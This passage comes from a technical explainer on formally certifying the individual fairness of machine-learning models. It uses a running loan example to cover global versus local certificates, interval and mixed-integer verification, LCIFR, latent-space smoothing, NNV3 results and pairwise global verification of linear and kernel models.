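Proving a claim about a population avoids effort on people who will never apply. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, object that a global certificate has to ensure fair loan decisions for a three-year-old billionaire. Their certificate instead bounds the average of Δ(x), both for the observed population and for every population sufficiently close to it.

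An average Δ(x) of 0.02 could mean that everyone faces a gap of 0.02, or that 2% of people face a gap of 1 and the rest face none. But at most 20% of people can have a gap above 0.1, since a larger group would push the average over 0.02. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes this kind of certificate as a bound on the probability that a randomly drawn neighbour violates fairness, which is a different claim from a bound on the average worst gap.

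The meaning of a claim about a share depends on what it is a share of. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* counts people in a test set, while Khedr and Shoukry count combinations of categories, regardless of how many people each contains. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, measure a share of the input space, where an improbable applicant can count as much as a typical one. A model could be "90% fair" by one of these measures and far less fair by another.

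### Why a useful yes-or-no model cannot pass globally

Suppose a global certificate says that any two people within ε = 0.05 of each other get the same label, and income runs continuously from 0 to 1. Take two applicants with incomes of 0.2 and 0.8 who are alike in everything else. The applicant with 0.2 must get the same label as one with 0.25, who must get the same label as one with 0.3, and so on. After 12 steps the chain reaches 0.8, so the two applicants must get the same label.

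In general, if each of the inputs x₀, x₁, …, xₙ is within ε of the next, then

f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ).

If a chain like this connects every pair of people, the model has to give everyone the same label. Reducing ε makes the chain longer but doesn't change the conclusion. At ε = 0.001, getting from 0.2 to 0.8 takes 600 steps. The people in between don't have to exist, because a global certificate covers every valid input.

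Izza and Marques-Silva prove the general result that, on real-valued features, no classifier that gives more than one answer can pass for any ε above zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls the requirement "unsatisfiable for any non-trivial classifier". If a useful yes-or-no model has a global certificate, the chain must therefore be broken somewhere, and it is worth finding out where.

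### Ways to break the chain

The usual approach, which Zhang and Sun take, is to use the simplest metric from the previous section, which lets only the protected attribute vary. An applicant with an income of 0.60 is then linked only to counterparts in other groups who also have 0.60, so the chain does not extend to other incomes.

Some verifiers hold only the categorical features fixed and let the numerical ones vary a little. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) observe in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that a model that passes such a test can change its label only when a categorical value changes. This is because a chain of small changes still connects all the numerical values within each combination of categories.

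Khedr and Shoukry retrained their Adult network and certified it as 100% fair in a test that allowed small numerical differences. If the verifier treated age and weekly working hours as continuous, then by the argument above the network's label cannot depend on either. Ignoring them may not affect accuracy much, since the retrained network scored 82.3% and the ordinary one 84.6%. But few readers would guess from "100% fair" that a model for predicting income could ignore how many hours people work.

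Coarse features also break the chain. The bank could put incomes into ten bands and count people as similar only if they share a band, so the label can change from one band to the next. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses discretised inputs like these, with ε as a whole number. But if ε is large enough for neighbouring bands to count as similar, the chain returns. If only people in the same band count as similar, a certified model can give opposite answers to people with incomes of 0.599 and 0.601, because those incomes may fall into different bands.

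Another option is to let the model decline to decide near its cut-off. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an "abstain" answer and forbids different answers within ε unless at least one is an abstention. Athavale and colleagues (2024) use the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen label. If its confidence in one person's label is above a threshold κ, everyone within ε of that person must get the same label. The 2026 paper argues that this can be too strict, and compares two people only if the model is confident about both, because low-confidence cases can go to a human for review.

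Suppose the bank in the loan example treats the score as the probability of a yes and sets κ = 0.6. Applicants who score between 0.4 and 0.6 then go to manual review, and they would make up a third of all applicants if incomes and savings were evenly spread. With the feature thresholds from the previous section (0.02 for income, 0.05 for savings and no limit on group), the scores of similar applicants differ by at most 0.127. The scores for an automatic yes and an automatic no differ by more than 0.2, so the model passes the 2026 test. It fails the 2024 test because an applicant who scores 0.61 can be similar to one who scores 0.49.

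A model can pass the weaker test and still treat similar applicants unequally. An applicant in group 1 who scores 0.61 gets automatic approval, while one in group 0 with the same income and savings scores 0.51 and has to wait for a review. A certificate that leaves out low-confidence cases does not cover this difference, so an auditor would have to check separately who is sent to review.

The bank could also settle for local certificates, but nobody within ε of the cut-off could get one, because they have a similar counterpart with the opposite label. These borderline cases probably have the most reason to want a certificate. Leino and colleagues prove that two people who have certificates but different labels must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, somebody halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels.

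### What the chain implies for scores

A certificate for scores does not run into the same contradiction, because small differences can add up along the chain. If the score changes by at most δ at each step, then after n steps

|f(x₀) − f(xₙ)| ≤ n × δ.

With ε = 0.05 on a feature that runs from 0 to 1, the two extremes are 20 steps apart, so setting δ = 0.02 lets the score vary by at most 0.4 along that feature. For the score to run from 0 to 1, δ must be at least 1/20, or 0.05. A smaller δ at the same ε requires a model that makes less use of the feature.

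The limit is tighter than it looks when each feature has its own threshold. If every threshold is 0.05, all the features can change at once, so 20 steps take the weakest possible applicant to the strongest, and the limit of 0.4 applies to the whole model. If the metric adds up the differences instead, two features of equal weight take 40 steps and the limit is 0.8. The same ε and δ can be twice as restrictive under one metric as under another.

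Certifying scores still leaves the decisions open, as the loan example showed at the start.

### What ε stands for

The meaning of ε varies between papers, so it needs checking before certificates are compared. So far it has been a distance fixed in advance, and a larger value makes the certificate harder to obtain. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses ε for a certified radius, the largest distance from a particular customer within which the label stays the same. The last column of the table above shows radii of this kind. With this meaning, a larger ε is better, and since the system reports a lower bound, the true radius may be larger.

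Other methods measure ε between people's embeddings in a latent space. Khedr and Shoukry describe one that trains its embedding to place similar people close together and certifies the neighbourhood in that space. They avoid this approach because the embedding is trained empirically, and a proof about latent neighbours does not show that every similar person is among them.

Latent distances are hard to translate back into ordinary features. The embedding from the previous section, for example, multiplies income by savings. With ε = 0.05, two applicants who both have savings of 0.4 count as similar if their incomes differ by up to 0.125. If both have savings of 0.1, their incomes can differ by up to 0.5.

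Some authors use the letters the other way round. Wicker and colleagues use δ for the distance between people and ε for the gap in outputs, as does *SMiLE* (2025), a method for building networks with guaranteed properties. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) sets ε = 0.05 as the largest permitted output gap. So "ε = 0.05" may define who counts as similar, or may allow similar people's scores to differ by five percentage points.

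### Choosing and reporting ε and δ

Some certificates are true but uninformative. If the output is a probability, every model satisfies δ = 1. A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies even δ = 0, and models can drift towards giving uniform answers during training. Khedr and Shoukry therefore report how often each model gives a positive answer. On a law school dataset, one form of fairness training raised the certified share from 7% to 52%, but the rate of positive answers fell from 21.5% to 9.1%, so part of the gain may have come from giving more people the same answer.

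The scale of the output also matters. *SMiLE* states its limits on the logit, the raw number that a classifier converts into a probability, and uses limits as high as 5 on one dataset. With a limit of 5, two otherwise identical people can have probabilities of about 8% and 92%.

A bank can even get a smaller δ without changing a single decision. Suppose it replaces its score with

new score = 0.45 + 0.1 × old score

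and keeps the cut-off at 0.5. An old score of 0.5 becomes a new score of 0.5, so the same people get loans. But every gap is now a tenth of its former size. The largest gap between similar applicants falls from 0.127 to 0.0127, and a model that failed at δ = 0.02 now passes.

One protection is to report the share of people whose scores are within δ of the cut-off, since only they can get a different decision from someone similar. For the loan model, that share is about 42%, assuming incomes and savings are evenly spread and δ is the largest score gap between similar people. Rescaling the score doesn't change this share.

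It also helps to report a curve of the smallest δ that the verifier can prove for each ε, rather than a single pair of values. The next table gives these values for two models under the weighted distance from the previous section, which gives income a weight of 1, savings 0.5 and group 0. One model is the original loan score. The other ignores group and savings, and its score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income goes from 0.25 to 0.75.

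| ε | Smallest δ, original score | Smallest δ, income-only score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At ε = 0.05 the income-only score looks fairer, and at ε = 0.10 the original does, so a bank that chose ε after seeing the results could make either model look better. The whole curve is more informative because its value at ε = 0 shows how much the score depends on group alone, and its slope shows how sharply the score responds to ordinary differences between applicants. A regulator who cares mainly about discrimination would look at the top row, where only the original score has a problem.

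Benussi and colleagues calculated δ for values of ε from 0.01 to 0.25, using networks trained without the sensitive features. They report that δ was above 0.5 for every network by ε = 0.25. Two probabilities more than 0.5 apart are always on opposite sides of a cut-off at 0.5. They also plotted curves to compare their training method, which used ε = 0.2, with an earlier one. Their theoretical argument that their method would do better applied only up to ε = 0.2, but the curves showed that their networks stayed well ahead at larger values.

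## Certifying one person's neighbourhood

A local certificate is the easiest kind to compute, and larger certificates reuse most of its techniques. The applicant x is fixed and the bank already knows the output f(x), so the verifier only has to compare f(x) with the model's outputs for people similar to x.

### Why nobody can check every case

Some neighbourhoods are small enough to check directly. If similar people may differ only in group, and there are two groups, then x has one counterpart, and comparing the model's outputs for the two is enough. But a continuous feature can make the neighbourhood infinite, as when all incomes from 0.59 to 0.61 count as similar to 0.60. Computers round numbers, so the list is finite in practice, but the standard double-precision format has about 180 trillion values in that range. Checking them all at a million runs a second would take nearly six years,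 and a second continuous feature would make an exhaustive check infeasible.

Random sampling can easily miss a violation. Suppose the inputs that get the wrong answer fill one millionth of the neighbourhood. Then 50,000 random samples have only about a 5% chance of including one, and it takes three million to raise the chance to 95%. A region this small is plausible. If the model gives the wrong answer only when each of ten features lies in a particular quarter of its permitted range, the region fills (1/4)¹⁰ of the space, or about one millionth. Searches that follow the model's gradients towards violations find far more of them, but still can't guarantee that none remain.

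### Bounds instead of cases

Verifiers get around this by calculating with whole ranges of inputs. Take a very small network that scores applicants by income alone, with the bank approving anyone who scores 0.5 or above:

f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1)

The applicant has an income of 0.5, and incomes from 0.4 to 0.6 count as similar. Both ReLU units receive positive inputs throughout this range and pass them on unchanged, so anyone with an income x in the range scores 0.5 + x − (x − 0.1) = 0.6 and gets the loan.

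Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values. ReLU(x) lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and ReLU(x − 0.1) lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The lower bound on the score is therefore 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the upper bound is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.8. These bounds are correct, since the true score of 0.6 lies between them, but they cannot prove approval because 0.4 is below the cut-off.

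A range like this is an over-approximation, which means it contains every output that can occur but may also contain some that can't. This one is wider than necessary because its lower bound uses an income of 0.4 in one term and 0.6 in the other, and no applicant has both. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) call this the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. They were checking networks that steer aircraft away from collisions, but the same arithmetic applies to loans.

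One remedy is to split the range and treat the parts separately. For incomes from 0.4 to 0.5, the same calculation gives scores between 0.5 and 0.7. For incomes from 0.5 to 0.6, it again gives 0.5 to 0.7. The two halves cover everybody, and neither goes below 0.5, so the verifier has proved that all similar applicants get the loan. Because x itself scores 0.6, it has also proved that no similar person's score differs by more than 0.1. (The true difference is zero.)

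Splitting the pieces further, which verification researchers call refinement, tightens the bounds. In this example, a piece of width w gives scores between 0.6 − w and 0.6 + w. With a cut-off of 0.59, the verifier would need 20 pieces of width 0.01, so applicants close to the cut-off take more work. Wang, Pei and colleagues prove that for any network with finitely many layers, a finite number of splits can make the bounds as tight as one likes. The verifier may still not reach a verdict if the true score is exactly at the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, everybody in this example passes, but the verifier couldn't prove it with any finite number of pieces.

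The number of features is the larger problem. Splitting each of 20 features once produces over a million boxes, and *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that input splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows.

It is often better to avoid the dependency problem in the first place. Wang, Pei and colleagues' program, ReluVal, carries formulas through the network where it can. It records the first unit's output as x and the second's as x − 0.1, subtracts one from the other, and gets 0.6 without splitting. In their tests, this removed about 86% of the error of plain interval arithmetic. It works only while a unit's input stays on one side of zero. If the input may be positive for some neighbours and negative for others, no single linear formula describes the unit's output. ReluVal then goes back to numerical bounds for that unit and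 uses splitting to limit the error.

### Encoding the network exactly

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) represents such units exactly by writing the whole network as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Good general-purpose solvers for these problems have existed for decades.

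Let z be the input to a ReLU unit and y = max(z, 0) its output, and suppose interval arithmetic has shown that z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the unit is always active and y = z. If u is at most zero, it is always inactive and y = 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the programme gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, together with four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

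When a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, and since y ≥ z, y must equal z. When a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, and since y ≥ 0, y must equal 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the values that the real unit can produce. The rest of the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so it is already linear.

The same device handles categories. If an applicant may belong to any of five racial groups, the programme has five variables that must each be 0 or 1 and add up to 1. A plain box around those five columns would also include an applicant who has 0.9 in all five.

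To find the largest or smallest output over the neighbourhood, the solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem much easier but brings back some over-approximation. Suppose incomes in the small network range from 0 to 0.2, so that the input to its second unit ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. At an income of 0.1, the unit's input and true output are both zero. With a = 0.5, the constraints also permit an output of 0.05, which would make the score 0.55 instead of 0.6. If the resulting bound is good enough, the solver can stop. Otherwise, it picks a unit, treats a = 0 and a = 1 as two separate problems, and repeats the process, a method called branch and bound.

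Twenty unstable units have about a million on-off combinations, so in principle the search can take very long. In practice, a small neighbourhood makes most units stable. Tjeng and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. When they calculated l and u for each image's neighbourhood, the solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average and usually did not have to branch. When they calculated l and u for all possible images, it averaged 58 seconds and about 650 subproblems per image.

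This also explains why published size limits vary so much. Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLU units, while *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* puts the limit of such formulations at a few thousand. The total number of units matters less than the number of unstable units, and that number depends on the network, its training and the size of the neighbourhood.

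With an exact encoding and unlimited time, the verifier is both sound and complete. Tjeng and colleagues note that with a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some people's cases undecided. Because x is a known, fixed person, the programme needs only one copy of the network. To prove a claim about every pair of people, the verifier has to let both vary, and *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* argues that local robustness methods are not sufficient for this.

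### LCIFR: dividing the proof between two organisations

In the cases so far, one organisation has the model, the applicant's data and the similarity rule. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) divides these among three parties. A regulator decides who counts as similar. A data producer holds the personal data and converts each person's data into a list of numbers, called a latent representation. A data consumer, such as a lender, sees only those numbers and trains a classifier on them. The paper's method, LCIFR, lets the producer and the consumer each prove half of the certificate.

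The regulator starts by writing the rule in logic. In Ruoss and colleagues' example, two people are similar if they match on every categorical attribute except race and differ by at most α on each numerical attribute. The rule can also include "or", so that the tolerance can depend on a person's age or grades. An exact encoding can represent all such rules if the individual comparisons are linear.

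Next, the producer trains an encoder, a small neural network that computes the representation. The producer repeatedly searches for similar people whom the encoder places far apart, then adjusts the encoder to place them closer together while keeping the representation useful for prediction. This training makes certificates easier to get, but it doesn't prove that the model treats similar people similarly.

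The proof begins with a particular person x, whose representation is z. The producer calculates the latent radius

r = the largest |zⱼ − z′ⱼ| over all people x′ similar to x and all coordinates j

where z′ is the representation of x′. (Ruoss and colleagues call this radius ε, although it is a computed result and not a tolerance that anybody chose.) With 20 coordinates, this takes 20 mixed-integer programmes. Everyone similar to x must now lie in a box that extends r in every direction from z.

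The consumer receives z and r and checks that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. For each alternative label, it calculates the largest amount by which that label's score could exceed the score of x's label. If the result is negative for every alternative, no point in the box can get a different label.

Every person similar to x has a representation in the box, and every point in the box gets the same label as x. Every similar person therefore gets the same label as x, which proves the theorem. The consumer doesn't need to know the regulator's rule or see the applicant's original data.

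Khedr and Shoukry's objection to certifying in a latent space does not apply here, because the producer calculates r after training. If the encoder still maps one similar person far away, r is larger and the consumer's check is more likely to fail.

The division of labour has a drawback, because the box may contain points that represent nobody. Suppose the encoder produces two numbers and the lender approves applicants for whom they add up to at least 0.5. Applicant x has 0.25 and 0.27. Among similar people the first number varies between 0.20 and 0.30, but the second always falls by as much as the first rises, so the total stays at 0.52 and they are all approved. But the box has a radius of 0.05, so it also includes the point with 0.20 and 0.22. The lender would refuse that point because its total is only 0.42, so the certificate fails even though both calculations are exact.

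### What LCIFR achieved

Ruoss and colleagues tested LCIFR on six standard fairness datasets. Their networks were tiny even for 2020, with an encoder of at most one hidden layer of 20 units and a logistic regression classifier. Under their combined rule, two people are similar if their numerical attributes differ by at most 0.3 standard deviations, whatever their values for certain categorical attributes, such as sex in the Adult dataset. For age in that dataset, 0.3 standard deviations is about four years. The next table gives their results for four of the datasets, with ordinary training first in each pair and LCIFR second.

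| Dataset | People certified | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% → 97.6% | 83.3% → 81.3% | 74.7% → 70.8% |
| Health | 24.7% → 97.3% | 80.7% → 80.7% | 77.2% → 76.5% |
| German Credit | 68.0% → 95.5% | 76.0% → 70.0% | 69.2% → 49.8% |
| Law School | 11.6% → 28.9% | 84.4% → 84.5% | 76.1% → 75.5% |

On the Adult data, twice as many people have a certificate, while accuracy falls by two percentage points and balanced accuracy by four. This result was impressive at the time, and the result on Health, a set of insurance and medical records, was even better.

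The German Credit result is much less impressive than it looks, because the certified model probably gave nearly everyone the same answer. In the test data, 71% of people are good credit risks. A model that called everyone a good risk would therefore be right 71% of the time, slightly more often than the certified model, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%, about the same as LCIFR's 49.8%.

On the Law School data, where the model predicts who passes the bar exam, most people still had no certificate after training. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the small weight they gave fairness, a hundredth of what they used for Adult. Even when similar people could differ only in race and sex, just 51.1% got a certificate. It is unclear how many of the others would get a different prediction from someone similar to them, and how many went uncertified only because the box was too loose.

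Certification took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person, averaged over the rules for each dataset. For a larger Adult model, with 200 hidden units and 200 latent coordinates, the exact solver certified 92.6% of people under a rule that let only numerical attributes vary, and took 31.9 seconds per person. A looser version without whole-number variables certified 91.4% in 1.13 seconds each. For most purposes the time saved justifies certifying slightly fewer people, provided the bank can run the exact solver on the few who fail the quick check.

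### Extending the method to images

Logical rules about features don't work for photographs. Two pictures of the same face with slightly different skin tones differ in thousands of pixels, and no practical limit on pixel changes describes that difference. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines similarity with Glow, a generative model that converts an image into a list of numbers and can convert it back without loss.

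To find a direction for pale skin, they average Glow's numbers over images labelled as having pale skin, do the same for the other images, and subtract one average from the other. Call the result v, and let z be the list for a particular photograph. The similar images are then

z + t × v, for every t between −ε and ε.

This is a straight line segment in Glow's space. It converts back into a continuous series of pictures of the same face, from darker to paler.

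Glow is far too large for mixed-integer programming, so the proof uses random noise. As in LCIFR, an encoder turns each image into a representation, and the certificate has two halves. For the encoder, the method repeatedly adds random noise to t and takes the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations. This technique, called centre smoothing, also gives a radius within which the smoothed representations of all similar images must lie.

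For the classifier, the method adds noise to copies of the representation and takes the most common answer. This answer cannot change abruptly as the representation moves. With normally distributed noise, if at least 85% of the copies get the same answer, moving the original representation by one standard deviation of the noise cannot change the most common answer. This gives a second radius, within which the answer stays the same. If this radius is larger than the encoder's, every image on the segment gets the same answer.

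Both halves estimate their radii from random samples, so either may be wrong. If each has a 0.1% chance of error, the certificate is correct with a probability of at least 99.8%. The remaining chance, at most 0.2%, is that the sampling produced a wrong certificate. It is not the share of similar images that may get a different answer, because a correct certificate covers the whole segment. The certificate applies to the smoothed model, so whoever uses it also has to make decisions with added noise and a majority vote.

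Peychev and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using models that predict whether a person is smiling. When skin tone could vary, they could certify an ordinary model on 0.6% of the test images and their own model on 98.0%. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. When skin tone, apparent age and blondness varied together, the certified share was zero for the ordinary model and 86.5% for theirs. Each image took up to six seconds, so they tested 312 images instead of the full set.

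Peychev and colleagues repeated the test on the same task and photographs, using another way of finding the direction for pale skin, which also needed a different scale for ε. The certified share for ordinary training was 34.0% instead of 0.6%. Subtracting averages can also pick up traits that tend to occur with the intended one. If people with pale skin in the collection wear more make-up, the "paler" versions of a face may have more make-up too.

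The proof covers only images that Glow can produce along the chosen line. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that a human observer might consider other images similar and that their certificates may not always hold in the real world.

### NNV3 and the state of the art in 2026

NNV3 (Tumlin and colleagues, September 2026) certifies existing models, which need no special training. Its fairness module comes from an earlier tool that *FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) introduced for financial models.

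NNV3 represents a region of inputs as a star set, which has a centre, a list of directions, and linear limits on how far to move along each direction. In the earlier small network, incomes from 0 to 0.2 are written as x = 0.1 + 0.1α, with α between −1 and 1. (This α is a coordinate, unrelated to the tolerance in LCIFR.) Each layer's sums turn one star set exactly into another, and the dependency problem does not arise because every unit's value remains a formula in α.

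When a ReLU unit is unstable, the exact mode cuts the set in two. The second unit of the small network has input 0.1α, so the cut is at α = 0. For negative α the unit outputs zero and the score is 0.6 + 0.1α, which runs from 0.5 to 0.6. For positive α the score is 0.6. Together, the two parts give exactly the scores the network can produce. But each unstable unit may double the number of sets, so a network with N units can have up to 2ᴺ. NNV3 also has an approximate mode, which avoids the cuts by using a larger set that contains both parts.

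To test one person, the tool switches the sensitive attribute, for example from male to female, lets the other numerical features vary by up to ε, and computes every output that can result. The person passes if all of these outputs fall in the class the model originally predicted. *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, documentation from VeriVITAL, the group behind NNV3, describes this as an ordinary robustness check with a particular kind of perturbation. As described, the test covers only neighbours with the other value of the sensitive attribute, so a woman's certificate would not rule out a different prediction for another woman whose working hours differ slightly.

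Tumlin and colleagues ran NNV3 on two networks trained on the Adult data, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and one with a single hidden layer of 50 units.

| ε | Certified, 24 hidden units | Time (s) | Certified, 50 hidden units | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.78 | 87% | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 | 86% | 2.64 |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.40 | 82% | 10.10 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 | 71% | 21.75 |
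| 0.07 | 50% | 3.41 | 50% | 39.73 |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 | 27% | 98.70 |

The certified share falls as ε grows, partly because more people have someone within ε of them on the other side of the cut-off. Larger neighbourhoods also make more units unstable, which slows the check, so some people may go uncertified because time ran out. The tool's score, the percentage of people certified, does not distinguish these timeouts from real counterexamples.

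The NNV3 paper gives these times as seconds per person. The 2024 paper reports 0.617 and 0.556 seconds for the ε = 0 check on Adult networks of apparently the same two sizes, with the same 89% and 87% certified, but describes these as totals for 100 people. One of the descriptions is probably wrong. For a bank with 10,000 applicants, the slowest figure in the table would mean about 11 days of computing if it is per person, or less than three hours if it is a total for 100 people. Either way, the time for the network with 50 hidden units grows by a factor of 137 between the smallest and largest ε, compared with 7 for the other network.

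LCIFR's 97.6% comes from a model that Ruoss and colleagues trained to be certifiable, whereas NNV3's 22% and 27% come from two networks with ordinary training. The two tests also define similar people differently. NNV3's lower figures are therefore not evidence that the field has gone backwards.

These figures probably also understate what current software can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks NNV fifth. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear upper and lower bounds for each unit, tightens them as much as possible, and branches on unstable units only when necessary. It does most of this on graphics processors. A bank could in principle run the same fairness check on whichever verifier is fastest.

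Rounding still causes problems for people very close to a cut-off. A verifier may find a counterexample with a score just below 0.5, while the software that runs the model computes one just above. Ladner and colleagues now rerun every reported counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a rival that claimed a proof. They admit that borderline verdicts can still depend on the details of the computation.

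NNV3 cannot yet analyse attention, the core mechanism of today's language models. Its fairness module changes only one sensitive attribute at a time, so a lender that wants a certificate covering both sex and race would have to extend the module or use another verifier.

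## Certifying every pair of inputs

A global certificate has to cover every pair of similar inputs, so the verifier no longer has a fixed applicant to start from. Both people are unknowns. The usual approach is to copy the model, give one person to each copy, add the similarity rule as a constraint that links the two inputs, and search for the largest gap between the outputs:

maximise f(x) − f(x′) over all valid x and x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

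If the maximum is at most δ, the model has a global certificate. The formula needs no absolute value, because swapping the two people reverses the sign of the gap.

For the loan score, suppose similar applicants may differ by up to 0.05 in income and up to 0.05 in savings, and may belong to either group. The gap is

0.6 × (difference in income) + 0.3 × (difference in savings) + 0.1 × (difference in group)

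and each term is largest when its difference is as large as the rule allows. The maximum is 0.03 + 0.015 + 0.1 = 0.145. An applicant in group 1 with income 0.60 and savings 0.40 scores 0.58, and one in group 0 with income 0.55 and savings 0.35 scores 0.435, so this pair reaches it. If the bank drops the group term, the maximum falls to 0.045.

This is easy because a given difference in income changes the score by the same amount everywhere, which may not be true in a neural network. The small network from the previous section, 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1), gives a score of 0.6 to everyone with an income of at least 0.1, so a local certificate for someone well above that level shows no gap. But between 0 and 0.1 the score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so two people in that range whose incomes differ by 0.05 have scores that differ by 0.05. A global verifier has to find that range by itself.

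It also has to keep the two copies linked. If it calculated each copy's range separately, it would find that both scores lie between 0.5 and 0.6 and could prove only that the gap is at most 0.1, twice the true maximum.

### What the second person costs

Verifiers built for local robustness can be used to certify individual fairness globally if the model is copied. Several papers say they cannot, which is true of a verifier that requires one fixed input. Khedr and Shoukry's tool, CertiFair, places two copies of a network side by side with no connections between them, and adds a final layer that outputs 1 if the copies give different labels and 0 if they agree. An existing verifier can then check whether the output is ever 1. Kim and colleagues also merged two copies and gave the result to α,β-CROWN, which found counterexamples within seconds.

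The main difficulty is the amount of computation. In a local check, most ReLU units stay on one side of zero because the neighbourhood is small. Over the whole input space, far more units are unstable, meaning they can be on or off depending on the input. Each unit also appears twice, once for each input in the pair. Copying a network with twenty unstable units raises the number of on-off combinations from about a million to about a trillion.

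John and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard even for quadratic scores. This can be shown using the maximum cut problem, a standard NP-hard problem in which the goal is to divide a set of linked points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Suppose each point has a feature between 0 and 1, and the score is the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all linked pairs. The lowest score is 0, when all the features are equal. The highest score occurs when every feature is 0 or 1, and it equals the number of links between the zeros and the ones. If the similarity rule lets every feature vary freely, the largest gap between two people's scores is therefore the size of the maximum cut. A verifier that always found this gap quickly would also solve the maximum cut problem quickly, and no fast method for that is known.

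Khedr and Shoukry note that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-hard too. These results concern the worst case, and problems in practice are often easier. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, the best mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

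### Linear and kernel models

John and colleagues built verifiers for three kinds of model. Their general procedure lets the user pick some categorical features, such as sex, and solves a separate problem for each permitted combination of their values. It may treat other whole-number features as continuous, so the search can include impossible people, such as someone with 1.5 dependants. As before, including them can't make a certificate false, but the verifier has to discard any counterexample that involves one.

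For a linear score with a separate threshold on each feature, the loan calculation above gives the complete answer without a solver. A solver helps when extra constraints tie features together, or when the question is about labels. Two people get different labels if one score is above the cut-off and the other is below it. If both scores are measured from the cut-off, their product is then negative, so John and colleagues search for the pair with the smallest product. Their method is sound and complete, and it took between 0.1 seconds and just under four minutes on each of eight linear models.

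The other models are kernel classifiers, which score a new applicant by adding up contributions from stored training examples. The weight of each contribution depends on how similar the example is to the applicant. With the polynomial kernel that John and colleagues tested, the score is a quadratic function of the applicant's features. They used the sum-of-squares technique to bound the gap between two such scores. For example, x² − 0.6x + 0.1 equals (x − 0.3)² + 0.01, and a square is never negative, so the expression is at least 0.01 for every x. The technique automates this kind of rewriting by searching for the largest number γ for which the gap minus γ is a sum of squares plus terms that the constraints prevent from being negative.

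Some expressions that are never negative have no such form at a given degree. The verifier can then allow squares of higher-degree polynomials, which gives tighter bounds but makes the problem much larger. For two people with 20 features each, raising the limit from degree 2 to degree 3 increases the main table of unknowns from 861 rows to 12,341. John and colleagues know of no upper limit on the degree a proof may need, so the method is not complete.

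In the experiments, the verifier certified both polynomial models for German Credit, in about 78 minutes each, and both models for a smaller credit dataset, in about half a minute each. It found neither a proof nor a counterexample for the Adult and fraud detection data. The German Credit certificates may not be worth much, because those models were right in 70.4% and 70.0% of test cases, about as often as a model that called everyone a good risk.

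The third kind of model uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, in which an example's influence fades quickly with distance:

K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

Here γ controls how quickly it fades. For each combination of a stored positive example and a stored negative one, the verifier solves an easier problem to find the nearby pair of applicants that looks most likely to fail, then runs the model on that pair. If no pair fails, it reports that the model is fair. The published proof is a sketch and doesn't explain why every other nearby pair must pass if that one does, so the RBF certificates deserve less confidence than the linear ones. The counterexamples are reliable because the verifier runs the model on them.

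Setting the protected attribute to zero during training was enough for every linear model, but the verifier found counterexamples in two of the four RBF models trained this way, on the Adult and fraud data. John and colleagues don't explain why, but the formula suggests a reason. A linear model gives no weight to a column that is all zeros in training, whereas the RBF kernel measures distance across every column. Every stored example has a 0 in the protected column, so an applicant with a 1 is further from all of them. With γ = 0.5, the value in these models, each example's vote shrinks to about 61% of what it would be for an otherwise identical applicant with a 0.

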